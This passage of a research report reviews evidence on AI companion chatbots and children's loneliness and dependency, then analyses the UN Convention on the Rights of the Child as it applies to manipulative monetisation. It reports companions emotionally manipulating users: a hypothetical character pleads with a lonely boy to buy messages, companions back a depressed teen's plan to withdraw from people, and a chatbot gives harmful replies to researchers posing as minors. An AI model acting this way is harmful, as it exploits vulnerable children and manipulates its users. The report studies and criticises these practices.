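| Longitudinal study, which questions the same people repeatedly | Whether heavy use or distress came first | Something unmeasured may drive both |
| One-time survey | How common an experience is and what tends to accompany it | Can't separate cause from effect |
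| Teenagers' own accounts | What comfort or dependency is like | People with strong experiences post more |
| Tests by adults posing as minors | What a chatbot will say to a child | Can't show how real children react |
| Individual cases | How a harm might come about | Can't show what would have happened otherwise |

### The trials on adults

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 adults, with an average age of about 40, talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the trial jointly. The team randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

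People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, socialized less and depended more on it. The coefficients were small, at 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socializing and 0.10 for emotional dependence. The team randomized the voice and the topic but not the time people spent, so this much-cited result is a correlation even though it comes from a randomized trial. The analysis adjusts for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose life became lonelier that month may have chatted more because of it.

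The design affected how long people talked, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text. That comparison is hard to interpret, because voice also made people talk longer, and longer use was associated with worse outcomes. Across the trial, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly. No group went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

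*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of an AI's warmth. The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Adding the vector made the open model Llama-3.1-70B more relationship-seeking, so that it joked, confided, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. Adding or subtracting it in different amounts produced five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to intensely friendly (+1).

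The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census, to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By design, some participants discussed personal and emotional topics and others discussed UK politics. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
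| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

Over the month, people came to enjoy the warm versions less but found them harder to give up. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew in every group, fastest with the warm versions, and mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern familiar from addiction research.

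The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting from the AI rose while their liking for it fell. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm version also discussed emotional topics. The figures imply that the pattern appeared in roughly 21% of people with cold versions and about 25% of those with warm ones, so it is a loose warning sign and far from a diagnosis.

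Moderate warmth (+0.5) produced the most attachment, while the most intense version put people off. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28 on the same scale. A company that A/B tested warmth would therefore probably settle near the level that produces the most attachment, even if it never measured attachment.

The average effect on emotional health was about zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm among adults like these is probably small. But people who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics. A comparison with 1,506 other adults who had talked to the chatbot only once suggests that the political conversations helped a little and the emotional ones made no difference.

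A smaller trial gives some reason to doubt that companions are unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the companion.

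### Why the adult trials don't settle the matter for children

The adults in the two large trials talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day because researchers asked them to. They had no character with a backstory, no notifications and no streaks. A child who chooses a character and talks to it for hours is using a different product in a different way. Both trials also report averages for broad samples, so they could easily miss serious harm to a small group.

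Children may also respond differently, partly because many young children believe that an AI assistant can be a friend. Radesky and colleagues also argue that teenagers who avoid the awkward parts of human contact get less practice handling them. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes a similar argument by Ha and colleagues, who call the process "relational displacement". A 40-year-old who sees friends a little less for a month probably loses few social skills, but a 13-year-old is still learning them. The effect of missed practice would build up over years, so four-week trials can't detect it. Many children might also get bored with AI companions sooner than adults.

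The closest thing to a trial with minors, *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), tested first impressions. It showed 284 US adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short chats about a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot was affectionate and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it gave similar advice in a neutral tone and mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings.

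Among the adolescents who would chat with at least one of two chatbots, one affectionate and one neutral, 67% preferred the affectionate chatbot, 14% preferred the neutral one and 19% liked both equally. Parents chose the neutral chatbot twice as often as their children did. On a five-point scale, adolescents rated their emotional closeness to the affectionate chatbot at 3.6 and to the neutral one at 2.8, but they didn't find the affectionate one clearly more helpful.

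Adolescents who preferred the affectionate chatbot were more anxious than those who preferred the neutral one, with scores of about 51 and 45 on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. Their parents also rated family relationships lower, at 47 compared with 52. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the neutral chatbot, so the estimates of these gaps are imprecise.

The participants read the chats instead of taking part in them, so the experiment provides no evidence about dependency. The neutral chatbot was both more honest and less warm, so it is impossible to tell which difference reduced closeness. A warm and honest version would have been a more useful comparison for designers of children's chatbots.

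### Whether loneliness comes first

Surveys often find that people who use AI a lot are worse off. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, which covered 20,847 people, found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. This association doesn't establish that chatbots caused the depression.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 children are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 40. Half of the lonely children and a tenth of the others start using an AI companion, which lowers each user's score by 2 points. The 180 users now average about 49 and the 820 non-users about 42. A survey would show that users are about 7 points lonelier than non-users, even though the companion made every user less lonely.

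Longitudinal studies try to get around this by measuring both things at least twice. In simplified form, they estimate two equations:

loneliness later = a × loneliness now + b × companion use now

companion use later = c × companion use now + d × loneliness now

If b is above zero, companion use predicts more loneliness later, as it would if companions made people lonelier. If d is above zero, lonely people later use companions more. Both can be above zero, in which case loneliness and use reinforce each other.

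*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes only one longitudinal result on adolescents, which suggests that distress leads to dependence on AI rather than the reverse. Among Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, partly because distressed adolescents used AI to escape or to find company. Dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health later. The study came out in 2024, so its participants used much weaker chatbots than today's, and it measured dependence on AI in general rather than on companions specifically.

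In adults, the link between chatbot use and loneliness depends on the measure used. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When the study measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness. When it used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly reduce connection. The paper describes its analyses as exploratory and recommends caution.

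Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied users of Character.AI, though not teenagers in particular. They surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person (−0.17). Less time with people in turn went with lower well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives the size of this route:

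−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A user whose intensity of use is one standard deviation above average would be about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower in well-being through reduced in-person contact. That effect is tiny for a typical user, though it could be larger for a few. Its direction is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured both in-person contact and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends first. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, possibly including some of those who were doing worst or had lost interest.

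*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes that a chatbot could both help and harm the same student. Its support may comfort the student directly, but a student who gets used to such undemanding company may find talking to people more uncomfortable and become lonelier later.

### What adolescents say has happened to them

Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports on a survey of 3,466 US adolescents aged 13 to 17, a sample it describes as nationally representative. According to Nagata and colleagues, 47.1% reported at least one harm related to chatbots, and 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Younger adolescents reported such encouragement more often. These percentages may well be shares of chatbot users only, because if they were shares of everyone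 surveyed, almost four in five users would have come across a harm. They are based on what teenagers remember a chatbot telling them and don't show how many were hurt.

The most detailed accounts of dependency come from Reddit. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues analysed 318 posts from the Character.AI forum by writers who gave their age as 13 to 17 (*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, 2025). They sorted the posts by six signs that researchers use to identify behavioural addictions such as compulsive gaming.

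| What the teenager described | Posts |
|---|---|
| Frustration at using it too much and failing to stop | 60 (18.9%) |
| Emotional attachment to a character | 43 (13.5%) |
| Putting the app before everything else | 40 (12.6%) |
| Losing relationships or becoming more isolated | 24 (7.6%) |
| Giving up hobbies | 16 (5.0%) |
| Quitting and then returning | 15 (4.7%) |
| Using it to improve their mood | 13 (4.1%) |

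One teenager spent 89 hours on screen in a week. Another skipped classes to use the app, and a third stopped answering the friend who had recommended it. Teenagers who cut down often did so after noticing the harm, after their offline life improved, or because changes to the app annoyed them.

These percentages don't measure how common dependency is, because Namvarpour and colleagues found the posts by searching a forum of over 2.5 million members for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy". That search would miss a teenager who wrote stories with a character for a month and then lost interest. The posts are better evidence that some adolescents recognize the problem and dislike it, which matters for the test of whether a child would endorse a feature on reflection.

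The larger Reddit analysis mentioned earlier, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, comes from the same research group and covers 3,930 posts. Some users felt guilt or grief about a companion they knew was artificial. But a language model classified the posts as probably written by teenagers, using clues such as references to parents and exams. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of its teenage labels were correct, and it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

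The evidence on sleep is especially thin. Nagata and colleagues write that problematic AI use is linked to sleep problems and friendship difficulties in adolescents, but at least two of the three studies they cite for this surveyed college students. For children under 18, the evidence is largely personal accounts, such as those on Reddit, where one teenager described skipping meals and losing sleep over the stories. A companion that keeps a child talking at half past ten very likely affects sleep, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

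### Tests with invented children and individual cases

Researchers posing as minors have repeatedly obtained dangerous replies. Education Week (2025) describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which researchers played three 13-year-olds who asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. Of 1,200 responses, 638 (about 53%) were harmful. The researchers wrote the prompts in advance to probe these subjects, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary conversations. OpenAI has since replaced the model.

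Another simulation, reviewed by Nagata and colleagues, bears more directly on dependency. A fictional depressed adolescent proposed withdrawing from people and talking only to AI companions, and 90% of the companions and supportive chatbots backed the plan. The result shows that a companion may fail to steer a child back towards other people when the child is depressed and wants to withdraw. How often real children propose this is unknown.

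Individual cases are the weakest evidence of how often harm occurs, but they can reveal dangers that are hidden in an average. A later section covers the deaths that families attribute to chatbots in lawsuits. Doctors have also described people whose psychotic symptoms began or worsened during heavy chatbot use. Nagata and colleagues conclude that chatbots may shape or amplify such symptoms without directly causing them. Selection is likely here too, since in a survey of 1,003 young adults, those at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively.

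### Benefits

The best-supported benefit is short-term relief. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it, and were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. They also got more relief than they had expected. Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 during a conversation, but this boost shrank over the month. Short-term relief still has some value for a lonely child, even if it doesn't make her less lonely in the long run.

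Many young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice find it helpful. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed people aged 12 to 21 in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of respondents had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About 92% of those who asked found the advice somewhat or very helpful. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) warns that this high rating may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to agree with people.

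In the same survey, 63% of those users had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for such advice. Some had probably told nobody about the problem itself either, though the figure doesn't measure that. According to *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year, and 40% of them received no mental health care. Without a chatbot, a child in that position may not talk to anyone about the problem. Some teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' sample said they could tell a character things they couldn't tell anyone they knew, and one who had dropped out of school at 15 credited the app with giving them a reason to keep going.

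*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites research in which a small proportion of users said an AI companion had prevented a suicide attempt. It adds that a chatbot isn't necessarily safe because users feel helped by it, since a child who feels better after confiding in a chatbot may put off seeing a professional.

Conversation practice is the benefit with the least evidence. Teenagers describe using companions to rehearse difficult conversations. In the 21-day trial, people who wanted to connect socially tended to see the companion as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their interactions with other people. But nobody seems to have tested whether a child who rehearses an apology with a companion then makes a better one to a friend.

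### Heavy use, attachment and dependency

The time a child spends with a chatbot can be a misleading measure of dependency. A girl who talks to Mia for only twenty minutes may be dependent if she does it every night when she means to sleep and no longer calls her friends. Another girl who spends two hours a day writing a detective story with a chatbot, but stops when dinner is ready, is a heavy user without being dependent.

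*The adaptive ecological trap*, an interview study of adolescents, defines AI dependency as a combination of three things: putting AI first and using it often, finding it hard to cut down, and noticing that it interferes with school, friendships or emotional life. It distinguishes dependency from attachment, which can exist without such interference. For example, a child may be fond of Mia as children are fond of characters in books.

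Questionnaires often blur these distinctions, and few have had much testing on minors.

- The Generative AI Dependency Scale has 11 statements about preoccupation, bad consequences and withdrawal. One is "I have trouble completing work or other responsibilities without generative AI", so a pupil who relies on ChatGPT for essays could score high without ever confiding in it. Nagata and colleagues offer the scale to doctors who treat adolescents as an example, but cite no validation in that age group.
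- The AIDep-22, which *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* uses, has separate groups of statements for emotional dependence, practical dependence, dependence in thinking and loss of control. That makes it better suited to companions, provided that researchers report the four scores separately.
- Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, evaluated a Spanish version of the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, again on students.
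- *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* did question adolescents, with a scale that its researchers adapted from one about human relationships. They pretested the wording with adolescents and found it reliable, but call the evidence for it preliminary. They also had no measure of whether AI use disrupted the adolescents' lives.

A reliable scale of dependence gives consistent answers, but it can still measure something other than dependence. Many of these scales count missing a companion as a symptom, although people also miss each other in healthy friendships. Without a question about lost sleep, abandoned friends or failed attempts to stop, a high score may show only that a child likes the companion a lot. The OpenAI and MIT trial used a nine-item scale for emotional dependence and a separate scale for problematic use. Its participants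 averaged only 1.45 out of 5 for emotional dependence after the first week, so most of them had little of it to study.

Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 22 empirical studies and rated 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Yan notes that terms such as attachment, reliance and dependence refer to different processes. Until researchers agree on a measure, any reported percentage of teenagers who are "dependent on AI" will mostly reflect which questions the researchers asked.

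### A study that could separate cause from selection

The cleanest experiment would give companions to a random half of a group of children who had never used one. Few ethics committees would allow that, given the replies that the tests above obtained. A study could instead recruit adolescents who already use companions, with their own and their parents' consent, and randomly assign them to three groups for six months:

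1. One group keeps using its companions as before.
2. Another keeps the same characters, but without pleas to stay, claims to have feelings or messages that call the user back.
3. The last group takes a break and gets something else to do in that time, such as a club or a game.

If the third group became less lonely than the first, companion use was deepening loneliness, and if it became lonelier, the companions were helping. A difference between the first two groups would show the effect of the manipulative features, separate from that of companionship. The researchers would also follow a large group of 11-year-olds who don't yet use companions, to see whether the lonely ones are more likely to start.

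Researchers would need to ask children short questions several times a day, as *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* recommends for young people at risk. A yearly survey can't show whether a bad day led to a long chat or followed one. App logs and sleep trackers would be more accurate than children's memories. Researchers should also record whether children seek professional help, ask them the morning after a late night whether they are glad they stayed up, and have staff ready to step in when a child is in danger.

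It would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of participants is:

children per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 children in each group, and detecting one of 0.06, the size Kirk and colleagues found for emotional conversations, would take about 4,400. Measuring loneliness beforehand would reduce these numbers considerably. The researchers should decide in advance to analyse the loneliest children separately, since a benefit for most children and serious harm to a few could average out to zero.

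Character.AI's decision to restrict open-ended chat for under-18s from November 2025 offers a cheaper test. Researchers could compare users who were just under 18 when the restriction began with those who had just turned 18 and kept access, since the two groups should otherwise be very similar. Some of the younger users will have lied about their age or moved to another app, which would make any effect look smaller than it was. Researchers would also learn little about 13-year-olds. The company already has the usage records, and the main thing missing is a survey of how those users were doing before and after the restriction.

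## Economic exploitation under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child

The UN adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989 to set out what governments owe to everyone under 18. Article 32 gives children a right to protection from "economic exploitation". The article clearly covers employers who exploit children's labour, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers companies that take unfair advantage of a child as a customer or a source of data.

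In a hypothetical case, a 14-year-old boy eats lunch alone at school and has told his AI companion, Leo, about it. The app gives him 50 free messages a day. One evening they run out at ten o'clock, and Leo's last free message reads, "Please don't leave me on my own tonight." A button underneath sells 100 more messages for $2.99, and the boy buys them.

There is little evidence on harm to children, and nobody could prove that this purchase harmed the child. His protection may therefore depend on whether the Convention requires proof of harm or only proof that the company took unfair advantage of him.

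### Two readings of Article 32

The first paragraph of Article 32 protects children "from economic exploitation and from performing any work" that could endanger them, disrupt their schooling or damage their health or development. The second paragraph requires states to take measures to implement this protection, in particular by setting a minimum age for employment, regulating hours and conditions, and providing for penalties.

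Article 32(1) uses the word "from" twice, which suggests two separate protections, one against economic exploitation and one against harmful work. On that reading, the conditions about danger, schooling and development apply only to work, and children are protected from economic exploitation even when none of those conditions is met. But the reference to work may indicate what the drafters meant by economic exploitation, which would limit the whole article to labour.

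Article 32 is usually read narrowly, as a rule about labour. *Article 36*, a summary for young people by Scotland's children's commissioner, describes Article 32 as a rule against exploiting children at work. The context supports this reading, because every measure that the second paragraph names concerns employment. The phrase "in particular" leaves room for other measures, but it would be odd to illustrate a general rule about commerce only with jobs. The drafting history also supports this reading, because after much debate the drafters tied the article to the existing standards of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, and did not try to create new protections.

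Little published work directly criticises the broad reading. The closest is a note of caution in UNICEF's *New frontiers in child labour*, a February 2026 brief for labour ministries. The brief acknowledges that some scholars want a wider meaning but deals only with child labour, and it asks for clearer concepts to "prevent both overreach and under-protection". That request concerns which online activities count as child labour, but overreach is an even bigger risk for a concept with no agreed threshold. Labour inspectors can check a child's age and hours, but they have no comparable way to tell when a sales pitch becomes exploitation. If every in-app purchase counted, the term would lose much of its force when applied to mines and sweatshops.

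Even the narrow reading could apply to some companion apps. UNICEF lists creating monetised game content among the activities that can turn from play into labour, for example when they involve sustained hours or structured obligations. The Trinity College Dublin audit described earlier found three companion apps that paid users in-app currency for creating characters. A child who spends every evening creating characters to earn more messages might be doing work that interferes with school.

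*The Child's Right to Protection against Economic Exploitation in the Digital World* (van der Hof, Lievens and colleagues, 2020) makes the main argument for the broad reading. It starts from the 1993 definitions of the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the Convention. "Economic" implies a material interest, such as a profit from producing, distributing or consuming goods and services. "Exploitation" means "taking unjust advantage of another for one's own advantage or benefit", and includes manipulation. Neither definition mentions labour, and the reference to consumption suggests that a company can exploit a child as a customer.

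Van der Hof and colleagues apply these definitions to three practices:

- **Profiling.** A website sells a child's behavioural data to the highest bidder, who then uses it to sell the child something. The child is exploited twice, by different companies.
- **Commercialised play.** Games hide advertisements, push children towards in-app purchases and include gambling elements such as loot boxes, which contain random prizes.
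- **Digital child labour.** Children earn money as influencers or professional gamers, often outside the protection of employment law.

The article predates today's AI companions, but it describes a similar technology, the connected toy that remembers children's conversations and may work product references into them. Its historical argument also applies to companions. When the drafters wrote Article 32, adults could keep children out of casinos and shopping malls. Now many children play and socialise in spaces that companies run for profit, so van der Hof and colleagues argue that the protection must apply there too. Van der Hof still held this view in a 2024 essay for UNICEF, and Leiden University's *Simone van der Hof writes UNICEF Essay* (2024) summarises its question as how to protect young consumers from "online economic exploitation".

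Under the broad reading, not every sale to a child is exploitative, because the advantage has to be unjust. Van der Hof and colleagues themselves think that banning all commercial practices from children's lives would conflict with the right to development, since children need to practise making decisions. The hard question is what makes an advantage unjust. The University of Cambridge's *Child rights in a digital world* raises it for education software, where a company may sell parents extras for a program their child already uses at school. The report sets no threshold for when this becomes exploitative.

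The earlier test for manipulation offers one answer, though van der Hof and colleagues' own definition differs by requiring an intention to trick or control. That requirement fits companions badly, because Leo could have learned to plead from a reward model without anyone at the company intending it. The 1993 definition, as they quote it, does not explicitly require intent, so a company that knows the plea works and keeps the money could still be taking unjust advantage.

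The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child could have settled the dispute in *General comment No. 25* (2021), its guidance on the digital environment. Van der Hof and colleagues' article grew out of a submission they made in 2019, while the Committee was preparing that guidance. Paragraph 112 refers to "economic exploitation, including child labour", which implies that economic exploitation is the wider category. But the paragraph's example is children who create and share content, and paragraph 113 covers their rights at work. The Committee deals with advertising and persuasive design elsewhere in the comment. The broad reading is therefore defensible, but the Committee has neither clearly adopted nor rejected it.

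### Article 36 and the case of the lonely 14-year-old

Article 36 offers a way around the dispute because it requires states to protect children from "all other forms of exploitation prejudicial to any aspects of the child's welfare". GlobalChild's *Article 36*, part of a guide to monitoring the Convention, explains that the drafters added it to cover "social" exploitation as well as the sexual and economic kinds, but gave no examples. The article now covers forms of exploitation that the other articles miss.

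Even if Article 32 covers only labour, Leo's plea can still come under Article 36. The table shows how each rule applies to different versions of the boy's app. The entries are judgments, because no court or UN body seems to have decided such a case.

| What the app does | Article 32, narrow reading | Article 32, broad reading | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a plain notice that 100 more messages cost $2.99 | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply, because the advantage isn't unjust | Probably doesn't apply |
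| Has Leo plead as the free messages run out | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies if the plea damages his welfare, for example by costing him sleep |
| Works out from his chats that he is lonely and charges him more | Doesn't apply | Applies most clearly | Applies if the higher price damages his welfare |
| Pays him credits to create characters every night | Applies if this is harmful work | Applies if the work is harmful or the terms are unjust | Could fill any gap that Article 32 leaves |

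The two readings of Article 32 lead to different conclusions about the plea and the loneliness pricing. The narrow reading doesn't protect the boy in these cases because he is a customer, not a worker. Calling him a worker because his chats produce training data would stretch the word, since he is chatting for companionship and nobody has set him a task. Van der Hof and colleagues also treat the taking of children's data as a problem of profiling rather than labour.

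The company might reply that he got what he paid for and enjoyed it. That is a good defence of the plain notice but a much weaker one of the plea, because someone who pays $500 for water in a desert also gets what they paid for.

Even with Article 36 available, the choice between readings of Article 32 matters in practice. Article 36 requires damage to the child's welfare, whereas the broad reading of Article 32 arguably requires only an unjust advantage. Because Article 36 covers damage to "any aspects" of welfare, a few nights of lost sleep might be enough, but someone would still have to show that the app caused it. Article 32 also requires states to provide for penalties, while Article 36 requires only that they protect the child. As of 2020, according to GlobalChild, the Committee had not raised any specific concerns under Article 36, so there was little to show how it would apply the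 article.

### What General Comment No. 25 says about commercial design

The Committee addresses practices like Leo's mostly in other parts of General comment No. 25, under rights such as privacy, health, play and freedom of thought. These rights don't depend on the meaning of "economic exploitation".

| Paragraphs | What the Committee says | Companion feature it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Data-driven business models may violate children's rights, for example through automated notifications that interrupt sleep | Late-night messages from a character |
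| 41 | Children should be able to tell commercial content clearly from everything else | A friend who is also the seller |
| 42 | States should ban commercial profiling and targeting of children, whatever their age, and the use of emotional analytics to promote products to them | An offer timed to a child's loneliness |
| 61–62 | States should prevent manipulation of children's thoughts and beliefs, including through inferences about their inner state | Replies selected for their emotional pull |
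| 67–75 | Companies should collect as little data as possible and keep it to the purpose they gathered it for | Confidences reused for advertising |
| 96–98 | States may need to regulate design that leads to unhealthy engagement, and should promote sufficient rest | Conversations with no stopping point |
| 106–110 | Digital play is valuable, but businesses should not target children with techniques that put commercial interests first | Streaks, random cards and gem packs |
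| 112–114 | States should protect children from all forms of exploitation, and from harmful services such as gambling | Paid character creation, slot-machine games |

Paragraph 42 is the most useful for the boy's case. It opposes using emotional analytics, meaning software that infers how people feel (for example from their words, voice or face), to promote a product. A companion can still infer that a child is sad, as it must to answer a sad message kindly. Leo may infer that the boy is lonely and suggest that he talk to his sister, but the app may not use his loneliness to sell him messages.

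In paragraph 62, the Committee goes further and asks states to ensure that automated systems are not used "to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". The Committee presumably meant manipulative influence, since the same paragraph asks states to ban practices that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought. But the literal wording would also rule out a maths tutor that encourages a discouraged pupil, or a story that makes a child laugh, so a law based on it would need to define the prohibited influence more narrowly.

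Two other passages support different answers to whether children should have companions at all. Under paragraph 15, digital devices should not replace in-person contact among children or between children and their parents. But paragraph 59 requires any restriction on children's freedom of expression to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The Committee also heard from children who worried that adults might not understand the importance of digital play. A government that banned companions for all under-18s would have to explain why it would not be enough to remove pleas, profiling and pressure to pay.

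The Committee's General Comment No. 25 builds on General Comment No. 16 (2013), which covers states' obligations regarding the impact of business on children's rights. Under No. 25, businesses should respect children's rights and remedy abuses, and states have to make sure that they do (paragraph 35). States should require companies to carry out and publish child rights impact assessments (paragraph 38). These duties cover any business that has children as end users, even if it doesn't target them (paragraph 39).

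This matters for companions because many of them are nominally for adults. *Explanatory Notes* (2024), a guide to the comment by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, points out that children use many products that companies designed for adults and for commercial purposes. An "18+" label doesn't end a company's responsibility if it knows that 14-year-olds use the app.

An impact assessment of the boy's app would cover how many buyers are probably under 18, how often they buy late at night, what Leo says just before they pay, and whether they are glad of the purchase the next day. The company could at least roughly answer the first three questions from its own records. Van der Hof and colleagues recommend such assessments but warn that many private companies lack the knowledge and resources to do them well. Publishing the assessments would let outsiders check a company's account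 of its own product.

### Best interests as a right, a rule of interpretation and a procedure

In the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 14* (2013), paragraph 6 explains that the best interests principle in Article 3 does three jobs:

- **A right.** When a decision affects a child, or children as a group, they are entitled to have their interests assessed and given priority. The Committee holds that they can rely on this right in court.
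- **A rule of interpretation.** If a legal provision has more than one possible meaning, decision-makers should choose the one that serves the child's best interests most effectively.
- **A procedure.** Decision-makers have to estimate how a decision will affect children, for better or worse. They must then explain what they thought was best for the children, which criteria they used and how they weighed other considerations.

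Article 32 has two possible meanings, so supporters of the broad reading can argue that the Committee's rule of interpretation favours that reading, which protects children from more kinds of exploitation. This argument is good but not conclusive. A supporter of the narrow reading could answer that a precisely defined Article 32 protects working children better, and that Article 36 already covers other forms of exploitation.

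Deciding what is best for a child means weighing factors including the child's own views, safety, health and particular vulnerabilities. The boy likes talking to Leo, and this should count for more at 17 than at 14 because the weight of his opinion grows with his age and maturity. Paragraph 83 makes age and maturity the guide when protecting children conflicts with giving them freedom.

The Committee also asks decision-makers to consider possible future harm as well as present safety (paragraph 74), and to prefer measures they can revise later (paragraph 84). Both principles suit a field with so little evidence about children. A regulator could limit paid messages at night without waiting for a ten-year study, but it should review the limit when better evidence is available.

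### Why "a primary consideration" allows balancing but not a token mention

Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration", while in adoption the Convention makes them "the paramount consideration". General comment No. 14 accepts that children's interests can conflict with other people's and that decision-makers may have to compromise (paragraph 39). So a regulator may consider a company's revenue or the interests of adult users alongside the child's best interests.

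However, children's interests have "high priority" among these considerations, and what serves the child best must carry more weight. The Committee explains in paragraph 37 that children are less able than adults to argue for themselves, so people tend to overlook their interests unless someone draws attention to them. For example, companion companies can send lawyers to consultations, which lonely 14-year-olds rarely attend.

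Suppose that a regulator is deciding whether companion apps may sell extra messages to under-18s after nine at night. It could write:

"We have considered the best interests of children but conclude that innovation and consumer choice outweigh them."

Under paragraph 97, it is not enough to state in general terms that other considerations outweigh the child's interests. A proper decision would set out what the regulator knows about late-night purchases, what children said when it asked them, and why any competing interest carries more weight in this case. It might then allow a few sales, with a spending cap and no pleas from the character. If the sentence about children can be deleted without changing the rest of the reasoning, it is probably a token mention.

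The wording still allows decisions that favor companies over children. Van der Hof and colleagues warn that decision-makers will in practice weigh children's interests against those of powerful companies, which may be directly opposed. Decision-makers have a duty to give reasons, which makes a bad decision easier to challenge but doesn't prevent it.

Article 3 also applies to companies less clearly than many summaries suggest. It lists welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures. General comment No. 14 includes for-profit organisations among "private social welfare institutions", but it describes them as providers of critical services that act on behalf of governments or alongside them. A companion app that sells messages from Leo hardly fits that description. The duty applies to the company indirectly, because paragraph 14 of the comment requires states to ensure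 that private businesses also treat children's interests as a primary consideration. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies the best-interests principle more directly, to actions by "public authorities or private institutions".

### How much legal force the Convention has

The Convention binds the countries that have ratified it rather than companies, so a child can't simply sue an AI companion's maker for breaking Article 32. The United States, home to many of the largest companion and chatbot companies, signed the Convention in 1995 but has never ratified it. US states can still adopt similar rules, but a child there has no claim under the Convention itself.

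General comments have less legal force than the treaty. Courts and regulators often take them seriously as authoritative interpretations, but they aren't binding. A government that allows companies to profile children for advertising is therefore ignoring the Committee's advice in paragraph 42, but it is debatable whether it is also breaking the Convention.

In the UK, which ratified the Convention in 1991, the position depends on where the child lives:

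- **Scotland** incorporated most of the Convention into its own law through an Act that took effect in July 2024. Public authorities there must not act incompatibly with it when they use devolved powers. The Act doesn't bind private app companies, and data protection and internet services are mainly matters for the UK Parliament.
- **Wales** requires its ministers to have due regard to the Convention when they exercise their functions.
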